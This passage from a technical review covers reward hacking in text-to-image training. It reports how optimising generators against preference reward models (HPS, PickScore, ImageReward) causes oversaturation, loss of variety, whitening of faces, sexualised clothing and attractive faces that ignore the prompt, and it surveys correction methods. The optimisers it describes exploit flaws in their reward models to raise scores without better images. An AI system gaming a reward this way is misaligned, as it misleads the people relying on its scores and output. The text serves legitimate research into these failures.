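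The comparison favours SRPO because SRPO was trained toward "Realistic photo" and annotators then judged realism, marking down the gloss and flat texture that its training discourages. The rise in excellent ratings for aesthetics, from 9.8% to 40.5%, is broader evidence of improvement. Excellent "overall" ratings also rose, from 5.3% to 29.4%, but this adds little because they required an excellent rating in every category. The improvement goes beyond what a user could get by asking for realism, since SRPO also beat the original FLUX.1-dev with realism words added to its prompts.

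SRPO depends on descriptions that the reward model has learned. "Painting", the most frequent word in HPSv2's training prompts, gave the best results, while the rarer "Cyberpunk" led to grid-like artifacts.

The drift also depends on which noise levels are used in training. In a test with PickScore, Shen and colleagues trained the generator on the noisiest quarter of the noise levels, the least noisy quarter, or all of them. Annotators compared the results for 200 prompts and marked the image that was most saturated, smooth or lacking in detail. They marked images from the generator trained only on the least noisy quarter far more often. Sampling mostly settles the layout in its early, noisy steps and the texture and colour in its late steps, so training on the late steps lets the optimiser directly change the features that these reward models score wrongly.

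### Preference mode collapse

A generator that makes every portrait glossy has lost variety, even though each portrait may look fine on its own. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) use "preference mode collapse" to mean convergence on a narrow range of high-scoring images, such as a single style or constant overexposure. Their test, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different faces, art styles, layouts or tones. A generator that ignores "low key" or "black and white" therefore fails to follow the prompt as well as losing variety.

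For tone, they measure the average saturation $s$, average brightness $v$ and contrast $c$ of every image, then add up how much each varies across the set:

$$\mathrm{PVS} = \mathrm{std}(s)+\mathrm{std}(v)+\mathrm{std}(c).$$

The style measure matches each generated image to the closest real painting and estimates how many different paintings an unlimited supply of images would match. It then divides this number by the same estimate for a separate set of real paintings. Layout variety is one minus the average overlap between the positions of objects in different images for the same prompt. A fourth measure compares faces.

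All the trained models in the table used HPSv2.1 as the only reward. Flow-GRPO is another reinforcement learning method, and D²-Align is the researchers' own.

| Training | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1-dev) | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
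| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.623 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

The two methods with the highest scores had the least variety. Flow-GRPO lost three-quarters of its style coverage and more than half of its tonal spread. Tonal spread does not show whether the images became lighter or darker, because a generator that made every picture equally dark would also have a low spread. The evidence that the images converged on overexposure comes from looking at them.

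Twenty people also judged which of the five models best reflected the variety the prompts requested. For tone, they chose the original FLUX.1-dev 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. Random choice would give each model 20%. This independent retest was also less favourable to SRPO than its creators' results. SRPO widened the range of styles but narrowed the range of tones, and its GenEval score fell from 0.663 to 0.623.

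### Correcting the direction of the reward

Chen and colleagues noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered HPSv2.1's score for a glossy picture. D²-Align replaces the chosen word with a learned vector $b$. With the generator frozen, the method forms two versions of the prompt's vector $e$, namely $e_+ = e+b$ and $e_- = e-b$, and rescales both to unit length. The corrected prompt vector is

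$$\tilde e = e_- + \omega\,(e_+ - e_-), \qquad \omega = 1.5 .$$

The method adjusts $b$ for 3,000 steps to raise the corrected score of the frozen generator's images. It then holds $b$ constant and trains the generator on the corrected score for 20 steps.

Without the rescaling, $\tilde e = e + 2b$, so the corrected reward is the original score plus a bonus for resembling $b$. This bonus is the same for every prompt. Since $b$ was fitted to images from the untrained generator, it should point toward whatever those images have in common. The correction may therefore work partly by keeping the generator close to its starting point, much as a KL penalty does. Fitting $b$ uses no human judgments, so $b$ may miss some of the reward model's bias or capture other things as well.

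Even so, the results show more than the generator staying close to the original model. D²-Align covered more styles than the original FLUX.1-dev, and people chose its images as the best of five 48.2% of the time. When Chen and colleagues added the same vector to DanceGRPO, tonal spread rose from 0.259 to 0.437, above the original's 0.408, and GenEval recovered from 0.522 to 0.641. HPSv2.1 lost most of its gain, falling from 0.361 to 0.319. Weaker optimisation could explain the recovery in GenEval, but not a wider range of tones than the original model had.

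Mixing in a second reward is simpler but less reliable. Adding CLIPScore raised DanceGRPO's tonal spread only to 0.344 and its GenEval score only to 0.581, well short of the full recovery that Xue and colleagues reported. Shen and colleagues argue that such mixtures only balance opposing biases, because CLIPScore leans toward underexposure and HPSv2.1 toward oversaturation.

### Oversaturation without a reward model

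Strong colours can also come from classifier-free guidance. If $v_c$ is the generator's prediction with the prompt and $v_u$ its prediction without it, the sampler uses

$$v = v_u + \omega\,(v_c - v_u).$$

With $\omega = 1$ this is just $v_c$, while larger values exaggerate the prompt's effect. Esmati and colleagues found that raising $\omega$ from 7 to 15 on Stable Diffusion 3 increased saturation from 0.506 to 0.583 and worsened FID from 32.6 to 39.2. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, where saturation rose more, FID went from 35.6 to 52.7. The higher FID means that the images as a group had moved away from the statistics of real ones.

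Changing the sampler can undo much of this. A tuned version of APG, an earlier method that reduces one component of the guidance, lowered saturation on Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 0.644 to 0.505 at guidance strength 15 and improved FID to 37.3. Such changes would not correct a bias towards vivid colours that reward training had already built into the generator's weights.

Varying only the reward while keeping guidance fixed can separate the effects of the two. Beltran-Velez and colleagues did this when they raised the weight on ImageReward, and the pattern held under other forms of guidance. Xue and colleagues recommend turning classifier-free guidance off while training FLUX.1-dev, so exaggerated guidance during training is an unlikely source of its oily look. Guidance is an even less likely cause of the muted colours under PickScore, because it raised saturation on all three generators that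 Esmati and colleagues tested.

### Plausible photographs and broken images

Nearly all the reward experiments in this area change the generator's weights, so the method does not guarantee realistic images, and the evidence that they are realistic comes mostly from looking at them. Reddish light, a muted palette or a bright white background can all occur in an ordinary photograph. The brightened ImageNet pictures are good candidates for on-manifold exploitation, particularly where the animal's anatomy improved at the same time. When variety collapses, every image can still look plausible, because the fault is that the images are too similar to one another and match their prompts poorly.

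Oily skin and overly smooth surfaces are less plausible in a photograph but normal in computer graphics. If the image manifold includes paintings and renders, images with these features can stay on it and still be wrong for a prompt that asks for a photo.

Images with fine-grained noise or grid patterns fall outside the range of realistic images. *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation* found that, with the same training method, too much weight on ImageReward added fine-grained noise, while too much on HPSv2.1 increased saturation and repeated objects without adding such noise. Both reward models shrink images to 224 by 224 pixels before scoring them, so the shrinking alone cannot explain the noise. *NormGuard* (2026) reports over-sharpening as a further effect of optimising HPS or PickScore. Published photographs are often mildly sharpened, but they rarely have bright halos around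 every object.

Saturation has no clear point at which an image stops being realistic. A neon sign in a real photograph can be almost pure red, but a face with the same colour values would look wrong. Pushing colours far enough drives large areas to the maximum pixel value, so the folds in a red dress, for example, merge into one flat patch. Cameras produce small patches like this too, so whether a picture is still a plausible photograph depends on what it shows and how much detail it has lost, not on average saturation alone.

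## Shifts in perceived race, gender and clothing

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) froze the generator and changed only its starting noise, unlike most of the researchers who studied colour and style. The people in the pictures still changed in race, gender and clothing.

They used ReNO, which penalises noise vectors of unusual length. *ReNO* argues that a well-calibrated frozen generator should not show reward hacking while its noise stays close to the usual distribution. In one demonstration, a reward for a single colour channel first recoloured a car and then began to change the background. The constraint kept the image from becoming a flat sheet of colour, but did not prevent these colour changes. Something similar seems to have happened with images of people.

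### Finding the starting images

The experiment used three generators that turn noise into an image in one step: SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α. The prompts named one of 15 jobs and a setting, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital", but nothing about the person. Ordinary noise would have produced too few non-White people to study, so Abdel Magid and colleagues searched for suitable noise:

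1. FLUX.1-dev drew three reference pictures for each combination of race, gender and job, from prompts that named all three.
2. A gradient search adjusted the noise for 200 steps so that the generator's image resembled the references, as measured by CLIP. The prompt at this stage named the gender and the job.
3. The search continued for another 200 steps with a prompt that named only the job.

From each starting point, they ran ReNO for 100 steps with one reward model at a time, once to raise the reward and once to lower it. *ReNO* recommends a mixture of rewards and at most 50 steps, so this was stronger optimization than the method's designers intended.

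The image labels are based on CLIP's encodings of portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had reported their own race and gender. These encodings were averaged for each combination of four races and two genders, and each generated image took the label of the nearest of the eight averages. The labels therefore describe perceived race and gender. Of the 1,800 starting images, 1,114 were labeled White, 461 Black, 147 Asian and 78 Latino. An even split would have been 450 each, so the search often failed.

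The evidence for realism is the frozen generator, the penalty on the noise, and sample pictures that look like ordinary output. This evidence is weaker than it is for best-of-N, but much stronger than in most fine-tuning experiments.

### Convergence on White faces

The table gives the percentage of each group that the classifier labelled White after optimisation. The last column is the White share of all 1,800 images after maximising the reward, calculated from the published percentages. That share was 62% before optimisation.

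| Reward | Asian to White | Black to White | Latino to White | Average | Average when minimised | White share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 93.2 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 89.2 | 25 | 95 |
| ImageReward | 83.7 | 80.5 | 64.1 | 76.1 | 30 | 90 |
| CLIP | 40.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 14 | 67 |
| PickScore | 30.6 | 8.0 | 24.4 | 21 | 24 | 54 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 15.6 | 5.7 | 38.5 | 20 | 27 | 44 |
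| Fine-detail control | 15.0 | 10.4 | 33.3 | 20 | 10 | 61 |

The control is a formula that measures fine detail and was not trained on pictures of people. According to the paper's main text, it rewards detail, but the formula in the supplement rewards smoothness. The researchers ran it in both directions, so the table covers both cases.

The averages give the three groups equal weight, although there were six times as many Black as Latino starting images. Pooling all the non-White images gives 88% for HPS, 79% for ImageReward and 35% for CLIP, so the weighting makes little difference. Images that began as White almost always stayed White under HPS (99.1%) and ImageReward (96.7%).

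Abdel Magid and colleagues call this demographic convergence. Not all reward models produced it. PickScore changed 16% of the images of White people to images of Black people, and the aesthetic predictor changed 18% to images of Asian people and 14% to images of Black people. Both reduced the overall share of images showing White people.

### A return to the default?

A sceptic could argue that the reward did little to cause the shift in perceived race. Each image of a Black or Asian doctor came from a long search for unusual noise, and any further change to that noise might return the generator to its usual output.

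Image generators usually seem to draw White people. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) found that SDXL, the model from which SDXL-Turbo derives, drew White people most often in 21 of 25 professions. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) generated 300 faces with PixArt-α before any optimisation, and a classifier labelled all of them White. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that, among newer generators, Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented White people more than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and FLUX Schnell did.

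Raising HPS turned 89% of the non-White images White, while lowering it in the minimisation runs turned 25% White. This partly answers the objection that any optimisation returns images to the default, since lowering the reward would then have turned as many images White as raising it. Some images do revert whether the reward is raised or lowered, but the direction accounts for most of the effect.

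Minimisation is an imperfect control, however. Minimising a preference score pushes the generator towards worse pictures, and its default pictures are not especially bad. The optimiser might therefore move away from the default even if the reward model's scores did not depend on race.

PickScore and the aesthetic predictor make a better comparison, because maximising them also favours attractive pictures. They whitened about a fifth of the non-White images, no more than the fine-detail control did. They also changed the perceived race of many White subjects, so they were not leaving the images alone. However, each reward had its own weight in the optimisation, so some may have pushed the noise further than others. Comparing the rewards at equal distances from the starting noise would be cleaner.

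The default may still determine what the final images look like. HPS could give higher scores to White faces as such, or to whatever looks most typical for the prompt, which for these generators is often a White face. In both cases the score rises without the image becoming a better picture of a doctor. But the 89% figure is for starting images that the researchers had deliberately made diverse. Starting from ordinary noise would produce fewer changes, because fewer of the starting images would show non-White people.

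### Whether the classifier favours the result

CLIP's race judgements are open to doubt because it treats White as the default. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) found that CLIP matched many White faces better with "a photo of a person" than with "a photo of a white person", and did this much less for other groups. However, that bias is in how CLIP matches images to words, and the Chicago classifier compares images only with other images. A constant lean toward White would also appear under every reward, but the classifier still labelled 91% of the Black images Black after optimisation with PickScore.

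The optimiser might also have exploited errors shared by the classifier and the reward model, since HPS is itself built on CLIP. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because optimising for ImageReward, which is not built on CLIP, whitened most of the images, while optimising for PickScore, which is built on CLIP, whitened few.

Brightness is harder to rule out as an explanation. Beltran-Velez and colleagues found that training on ImageReward made pictures brighter and whiter, and CLIP might encode a brighter picture of the same person closer to the White portraits. Abdel Magid and colleagues rejected a direct measure of skin tone because lighting affected it too much. Their classifier can also use features such as hair and face shape, but lighting could still affect it.

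Mannering and colleagues found some support using an independent classifier trained on FairFace, a dataset of faces balanced by race. They could not use it to test HPS for whitening, because the PixArt-α faces were all White to begin with. They also fine-tuned a small generator of celebrity faces on PickScore, and the classifier often labelled previously non-White faces as White afterwards. The change therefore does not depend on a CLIP classifier, but this result conflicts with the mild effect of PickScore under noise optimisation. The fine-tuning changed the generator's weights and had no penalty on the noise, which may explain the difference.

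*Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes an earlier case in which the starting person's identity was known. A CLIP-guided generator started from a picture of a person who identified as Black and, when prompted for "an American person", lightened the skin. The obvious next test for the HPS and ImageReward results would be to have people label the images before and after optimisation.

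### Gender and clothing

Perceived gender changed less often than race, and the direction was less consistent. ImageReward turned 39% of the women into men and 10% of the men into women. For CLIP the figures were 26% and 13%, for HPS 16% and 13%, and for PickScore 11% and 12%.

Mannering and colleagues found a shift in the opposite direction when they ran ReNO with HPSv2.1 on prompts that asked for a face and named no job. In their results, 61 faces changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male. Which gender a reward model favors may therefore depend heavily on the prompt.

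For clothing, Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts that stated the person's gender, such as "full body photo of a female eating a pizza". Some prompts also stated race. An automatic classifier rated the sexual content of each image as neutral, low, medium or high, and images rated above neutral counted as sexualised. PickScore raised the rate of sexualised images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, averaged over the three generators. The increase was largest with PixArt-α, at 25 points.

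Counting "low" as sexualised could make a small change look serious, so a second measure is useful. The researchers calculated bare skin on the body as a share of the visible person, excluding the face from the numerator so that close-up portraits would not inflate the figure. Under PickScore, this share rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The sample pictures include undressing, sexualised poses and nudity, which are irrelevant to depicting someone eating a pizza.

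PickScore had a mild effect on race but the strongest effect on clothing, so a reward model that seems safe on one attribute may be the worst on another.

### Scoring matched images

The results of noise optimisation depend on both the reward model and the generator. The second part of the study leaves out the generator and uses the reward model to score sets of existing images against the same prompt. The images in each set differ mainly in the subject's race or gender. They come from CausalFace, which contains synthetic faces, and from SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS, which show people at work and in other settings. The datasets include the labels, so this part does not use the Chicago classifier.

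For each reward model, dataset and prompt, Abdel Magid and colleagues fitted

$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race}\times\text{gender}) + \varepsilon ,$$

where $s$ is the score, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures the gap between women and men, and $\beta_3$ measures how far that gap differs by race. If the score depended only on quality and the images were equally good, all three coefficients would be close to zero.

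HPS and ImageReward generally ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". CLIP generally ranked Black subjects last. VQAScore, which is based on a vision-language model's probability of answering "Yes", ranked White subjects first for positive descriptions and much lower for negative ones.

On average, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the widest gender gaps named an occupation. The researchers compared these gaps with US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures and found that each gender tended to score higher for jobs in which it is the majority. Men also scored higher for many majority-female jobs, but the reverse did not happen.

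Reasonable guessing could explain part of these gaps. A face alone does not show whether someone is a nurse, but most nurses are women, so a model that predicts whether the caption fits is more accurate if it uses the share of women in the job. The gaps were indeed smaller in SocialCounterfactuals, where uniforms and backgrounds show the job. But such guessing would not explain why men scored higher in jobs held mostly by women.

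Even a sensible guess becomes a problem once a generator optimises it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a generator draws women for 60% of nurses and the reward model scores images of women one point higher. In the tilted distribution at $\lambda = 3$, the odds of a woman rise from 1.5 to about 30, so 97% of the nurses are women. The real share is higher than 60%, but well below 97%.

The matched images are imperfect pairs because they can also differ in earrings, facial hair or background. Taylor and colleagues found a related pattern in the LAION aesthetic predictor, which was more likely to score images above 6.5 if their captions mentioned women than if they mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people.

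### A conflicting audit

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, found a different ranking by race. They used FLUX to generate images of people from seven ethnic groups doing everyday things, then scored the images against prompts that specified only "a person". HPSv2.0 scored images of White people lowest, and HPSv2.1 scored them second lowest. This seems to weaken Abdel Magid and colleagues' suggestion that HPS's high scores for White subjects could directly explain the convergence, because the ranking evidently changes with the images and prompts.

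Cai and colleagues then fine-tuned a video generator on each reward model. They report that HPSv2.1 improved the balance for White and Black people, but their published deviations add up only if they compared each group's share with an equal split among the groups that appeared. On that basis, White people appeared in 89% of the videos before training, 87% after training on HPSv2.0, 93% after HPSv2.1 and 88% after PickScore. Training on either version of HPS reduced the number of ethnic groups that appeared from four to two.

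The results for gender are clearer. Men made up about 90% of the people before training, 96% after training on HPSv2.0, 61% on HPSv2.1 and 69% on PickScore. These shifts match the reward models' preferences, since HPSv2.0 favoured men and the other two slightly favoured women.

To test the cause directly, Cai and colleagues also built 2.94 million pairs of images that showed the same activity and ethnic group but a different gender. They trained one reward model with the man always labeled as preferred and another with the woman always labeled as preferred. The share of men was 98% after fine-tuning with the first model and 65% after fine-tuning with the second. Only the labels differed between the two training sets, so preference labels alone can change the gender of the people shown.

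### Why single images look fine

Pictures of a White doctor and a Black doctor are both good responses to the prompt "photo of a doctor", and a fair judge scoring each image on its own would give them the same score. The reward model's error is the small difference between the scores it gives them, which nobody can detect by looking only at the higher-scoring image.

The change can be detected only by measuring proportions across a whole set of images. In the HPS experiment, 62% of the images were White before optimisation and 95% after. Ten images drawn at random would all be White less than 1% of the time before optimisation and about 60% of the time after. A single image would provide almost no evidence of the shift, and a realism test would pass every image in both sets.

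Someone who sees the starting image, such as a user who asks for a better version of a portrait, will notice at once if the result shows a person of another race. Abdel Magid and colleagues designed the experiment with this kind of editing in mind. A single sexualised picture can also be objectionable, although it takes many to show that women are affected more than men.

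## Prompts for unattractive faces and unconventional art

A prompt for an unattractive face makes an explicit request, and anyone can see when a single picture contradicts it. If a reward model scores a beautiful face higher under that prompt, its preference for beauty has overridden the request. A prompt such as "photo of a doctor" leaves the doctor's race open, so no single picture can contradict it on race.

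Mannering and colleagues traced the preference for attractive faces from people who rate images to the reward models trained on such ratings, and to the pictures that score highest.

### Attractive faces in human ratings

They recruited 51 people online and kept the responses of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces, believing that AI had generated all of them. Half the faces were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. The instructions asked for a ranking by either "image fidelity/quality" or "aesthetic preference", depending on the version. Participants then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

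The main test compares only the two photographs in each set, so a generator's mistakes can't affect it. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, whether the instructions asked them to judge technical fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetics (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger under the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028).

Psychologists call a similar pattern the attractiveness halo effect, in which people credit attractive faces with unrelated qualities such as intelligence. *What is beautiful is still good* (2024) found that beauty filters raised almost everyone's perceived attractiveness but weakened its link with perceived intelligence and trustworthiness. The paper suggests that the halo effect levels off once a face is attractive enough. If image ratings level off too, a reward model that has learned only that ratings rise with attractiveness would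 keep favouring changes that people no longer care about.

Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, which weakens the study a little because a high rank may have led them to give a high rating. The photographs could also differ in lighting, although none had the dataset's "blurry" label.

Mannering and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people were more likely to judge attractive faces to be real. Visual checks of realism may therefore be less reliable for portraits, because a generated face could seem more realistic simply by being more attractive.

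### A simulated leaderboard

Public leaderboards turn votes between pairs of images into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser. A side that leads by $D$ points should win this share of comparisons:

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}} .$$

Mannering and colleagues simulated a leaderboard from their participants' rankings. From each set, they entered the less attractive photograph for one team and the more attractive AI-generated face for the other. They then reversed the selection. The leads in the table are averages over 10,000 runs with the comparisons in random order.

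| Teams | Mean attractiveness | Lead, fidelity wording | Lead, aesthetic wording | Lead, all participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less attractive photographs, more attractive AI faces | 34 and 68 | AI by 117 | AI by 131 | AI by 124 |
| More attractive photographs, less attractive AI faces | 64 and 54 | AI by 3 | photographs by 24 | photographs by 12 |

A lead of 124 points corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. For scale, *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a full programme of reinforcement learning that raised an image generator's rating on a public leaderboard by 78 points.

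Asking about fidelity instead of aesthetics cut the AI team's lead only from 131 to 117 points. Attractiveness may not explain all of that lead, since under the fidelity wording the AI faces tied with the photographs even when the AI faces were less attractive. The simulation demonstrates a vulnerability but does not measure how distorted any existing leaderboard is, because the researchers chose the teams to differ in attractiveness and real leaderboards cover much more than faces.

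### Forty facial attributes

To check whether reward models had learned the same preference, Mannering and colleagues used an editing network to change one attribute at a time in 100 CelebA-HQ portraits. The dataset labels 40 attributes, including hair colour, face shape and "attractive". Editing each attribute at four random strengths produced 16,000 images, which the reward models scored against the caption "a photo of a face". MPS, in the table below, is a 2024 reward model trained on 918,000 comparisons.

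| Reward model | Attribute most correlated with the score | Its correlation | Correlation for "attractive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | attractive | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| PickScore | attractive | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | attractive | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| MPS | attractive | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | narrow eyes | −0.39 | 0.30 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | blond hair | 0.37 | at most 0.31 in size |
| CLIP | heavy makeup | −0.33 | at most 0.27 in size |

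HPSv2.1, PickScore and MPS all started from CLIP, which does not show the pattern, so the pattern probably comes from the preference training. "Chubby" faces also lost points under HPSv2.1 (−0.58), MPS (−0.46) and HPSv3 (−0.45).

ImageReward's lower correlation fits the experiment on wording. Its annotators ranked images by match to the text, fidelity and harmlessness, whereas PickScore's annotators were asked to click the image they "personally prefer". Detailed captions removed ImageReward's bias but only reduced that of the other four. However, ImageReward also has a different base network and different training images, so the instructions may not be the whole reason.

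The editing network could have changed several features at once or drawn some edits better than others, so the researchers repeated the test on real photographs. They used HPSv3, the only one of the five preference models trained on both real and generated images. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 on both CelebA-HQ and SCUT-FBP5500, a set of 5,500 faces with beauty ratings from 1 to 5.

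A correlation of 0.35 means that attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in the scores. This is modest, but a failure of realism can't explain it, because the pictures were not generated or optimised. Flattering light might still raise both the rating and the score. Among the CelebA-HQ attributes, "attractive" was the best predictor of HPSv3's score by a wide margin. In a regression that drops weaker predictors as a penalty increases, it stayed in until the penalty reached 0.63, while the next attribute, wearing a hat, dropped out at 0.25.

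The preference for attractive faces can outweigh visible faults in an image. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, drew an attractive face with misshapen irises and unnatural teeth. GPT-Image-2, from 2026, redrew a blurred copy of it as an unattractive face without obvious faults. HPSv2.1, PickScore, ImageReward and MPS all scored the Stable Diffusion face higher.

### A request for an unattractive face

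These correlations don't show what happens when an optimiser maximises the score, so Mannering and colleagues ran ReNO for 20 steps with HPSv2.1 as the only reward and the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". HPSv2.1 also received the prompt, so it had the information needed to score unattractive faces higher. A separate network estimated the attractiveness of 5,000 images per generator on a scale from 0 to 1.

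On PixArt-α, average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 while the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. On SDXL-Turbo, attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69 and the score from 0.282 to 0.309. SD-Turbo's faces also became more attractive as their score rose from 0.241 to 0.330. PixArt-α followed the prompt before the optimisation, but its higher-scoring images no longer did.

PixArt-α's ordinary output for this prompt was an unattractive face, and the optimisation moved away from it. A return to the generator's default therefore does not explain this change, though it might explain some of the changes in race.

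The evidence for realism is the same as in the experiments on race, but with 20 steps instead of 100. Like those experiments, this one used a single reward at a time, which *ReNO* describes as easier to exploit than a mixture. The penalty may well have worked as intended, since an attractive face is just as natural as an unattractive one.

The attractiveness estimates are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. The network matched CelebA's "attractive" label on 81% of the photographs held back for testing. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) compared three other automated measures with the opinions of 550 people and found correlations of only 0.48 to 0.61. But the jump from 0.15 to 0.87 is too large to dismiss for that reason, and it is also visible in the sample images.

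In a longer run of 50 steps, Mannering and colleagues compared prompts for an unattractive face, a face and an attractive face, with 100 images for each. Attractiveness rose under all three prompts, and almost all the faces ended up very attractive, so the word "unattractive" had almost no effect by the end.

It helps to split the score into general taste $a(x)$, which ignores the prompt, and fit to the prompt $m(x,c)$:

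$$r(x,c) = a(x) + m(x,c).$$

An attractive face $x'$ then outscores an unattractive face $x$ whenever

$$a(x') - a(x) \;>\; m(x,c) - m(x',c).$$

The left side is the gain in taste and the right side is the loss in fit. Requests for unattractive faces are presumably rare in preference data, so a reward model has few examples from which to learn a large penalty for ignoring them. The split also suggests using "unattractive face" and "attractive face" as SRPO's two opposed descriptions, since its subtraction would then cancel $a(x)$.

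Fine-tuning had a similar effect with ordinary prompts. Mannering and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and their small celebrity-face generator on PickScore. In both models, predicted attractiveness trended upwards over three rounds of training, and the faces became younger. Some sample images also lost visible flaws, so the training brought some real improvement along with the shift in taste.

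Generators can handle such requests badly even without a reward. Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, prompted two generators for people with traits such as a wide nose, and found that "ugly" traits consistently led to more sexualised pictures. Alvero and colleagues compared faces from 23 generators with photographs. People rated the faces from every generator as more attractive than the photographs, by 0.3 to 2.1 points on a seven-point scale, although the prompts never mentioned looks. Preference training, training data and filtering are all possible causes of that gap. The ReNO experiment avoids this uncertainty because it compares the same generator before and after optimisation.

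### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from the scores. They argue that a score should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. For a score $S$ and predicted attractiveness $A$, they use the correction

$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1 ,$$

and choose the two constants to minimise

$$\mathcal L = \|S-\hat S\|^2 + \lambda\, I(A;\hat S).$$

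The first term keeps the new score close to the old one. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero when neither helps predict the other.

They generated 10,000 portraits with each of five generators, from prompts that did not mention attractiveness. For each combination of reward model and generator, they fitted the constants on 1,000 images and tested them on the other 9,000. On images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between HPSv3's score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all 20 combinations, the range of correlations fell from 0.07 to 0.35 before, to −0.01 to 0.11 after.

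The change to the scores can be small. If the score and attractiveness both have a standard deviation of 1, subtracting about 0.25 points from the score for each unit of attractiveness lowers their correlation from 0.33 to 0.09 and keeps about 90% of the score's variance.

A correction this weak would probably not have stopped the optimiser. PixArt-α's unoptimised images had standard deviations of 0.009 in score and 0.14 in attractiveness. If the correlation between the two was 0.3, removing it completely would lower an image's score by $0.3 \times 0.009/0.14 \approx 0.019$ points per unit of attractiveness. The optimised faces gained 0.72 units, so they would lose 0.014 points and keep 0.050 of the 0.064 they had gained. The estimate is rough, but it illustrates extremal Goodhart again, because the slope comes from unoptimised images and is applied to optimised ones.

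The formula also treats every prompt alike, so it would penalise an attractive face even when the user had asked for one. A generator trained on the corrected score could raise it by exploiting errors in the attractiveness predictor, which gives the optimiser a second network to exploit. Mannering and colleagues regard the effect of the instructions as the more durable finding, since the correction leaves the bias in the preference data.

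### Deliberately unconventional images

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, found the same conflict well beyond faces. They started with 300 ordinary image captions. For each of 12 aspects of a picture, such as lighting, colour and emotion, they also had a description of what annotators usually mark as bad. A language model combined each caption with two to four of these descriptions into a prompt that asked for, for example, dim light and clashing colours.

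Each generator then made one picture from the plain caption and one from the unconventional prompt. The reward models scored both against the unconventional prompt. A large vision-language model decided which picture followed that prompt better, and its decisions agreed closely with those of human judges.

One example prompt specified poor lighting and a noisy, low-quality look. HPSv3 scored the picture that matched it 0.17 and the clean one 11.56. Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, that gap implies that people would choose the clean picture more than 99.99% of the time.

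The table compares accuracy on this task with an older measure of success. Ma, Shui and colleagues, who built HPSv3, tested how closely each model's ranking of generators matched people's ranking. The two studies used different versions of CLIP and HPSv2.

| Scoring model | Picked the picture that followed the prompt | AUROC | Correlation with people's ranking of generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% | 0.89 | not tested |
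| CLIP | 91.3% | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| PickScore | 85.1% | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| MPS | 70.6% | 0.58 | not tested |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 0.39 | 0.94 |

Accuracy and F1 make most of these models look better than they are. The published scores imply that the unconventional picture was the right answer in at least nine pairs out of ten, so a model that always picked it would score very well. AUROC corrects for this imbalance because guessing scores 0.5 regardless of how often each answer is right. By that measure, CLIP and BLIP still score highest, and HPSv3 is still worse than guessing.

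The two models that agreed most with people about generators did worst on unconventional prompts, though this pattern is suggestive at best because the last column covers only five models. CLIP and BLIP could identify the picture that fitted the prompt, so the prompts were not too hard for networks of this kind. Guo and colleagues conclude that the preference training caused the failure.

In a more controlled test, Guo and colleagues generated pictures of happy people and edited only their expressions to make them angry, fearful or sad. Given a prompt for the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching picture higher than the happy one 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so 96%, 79% and 95% of the time.

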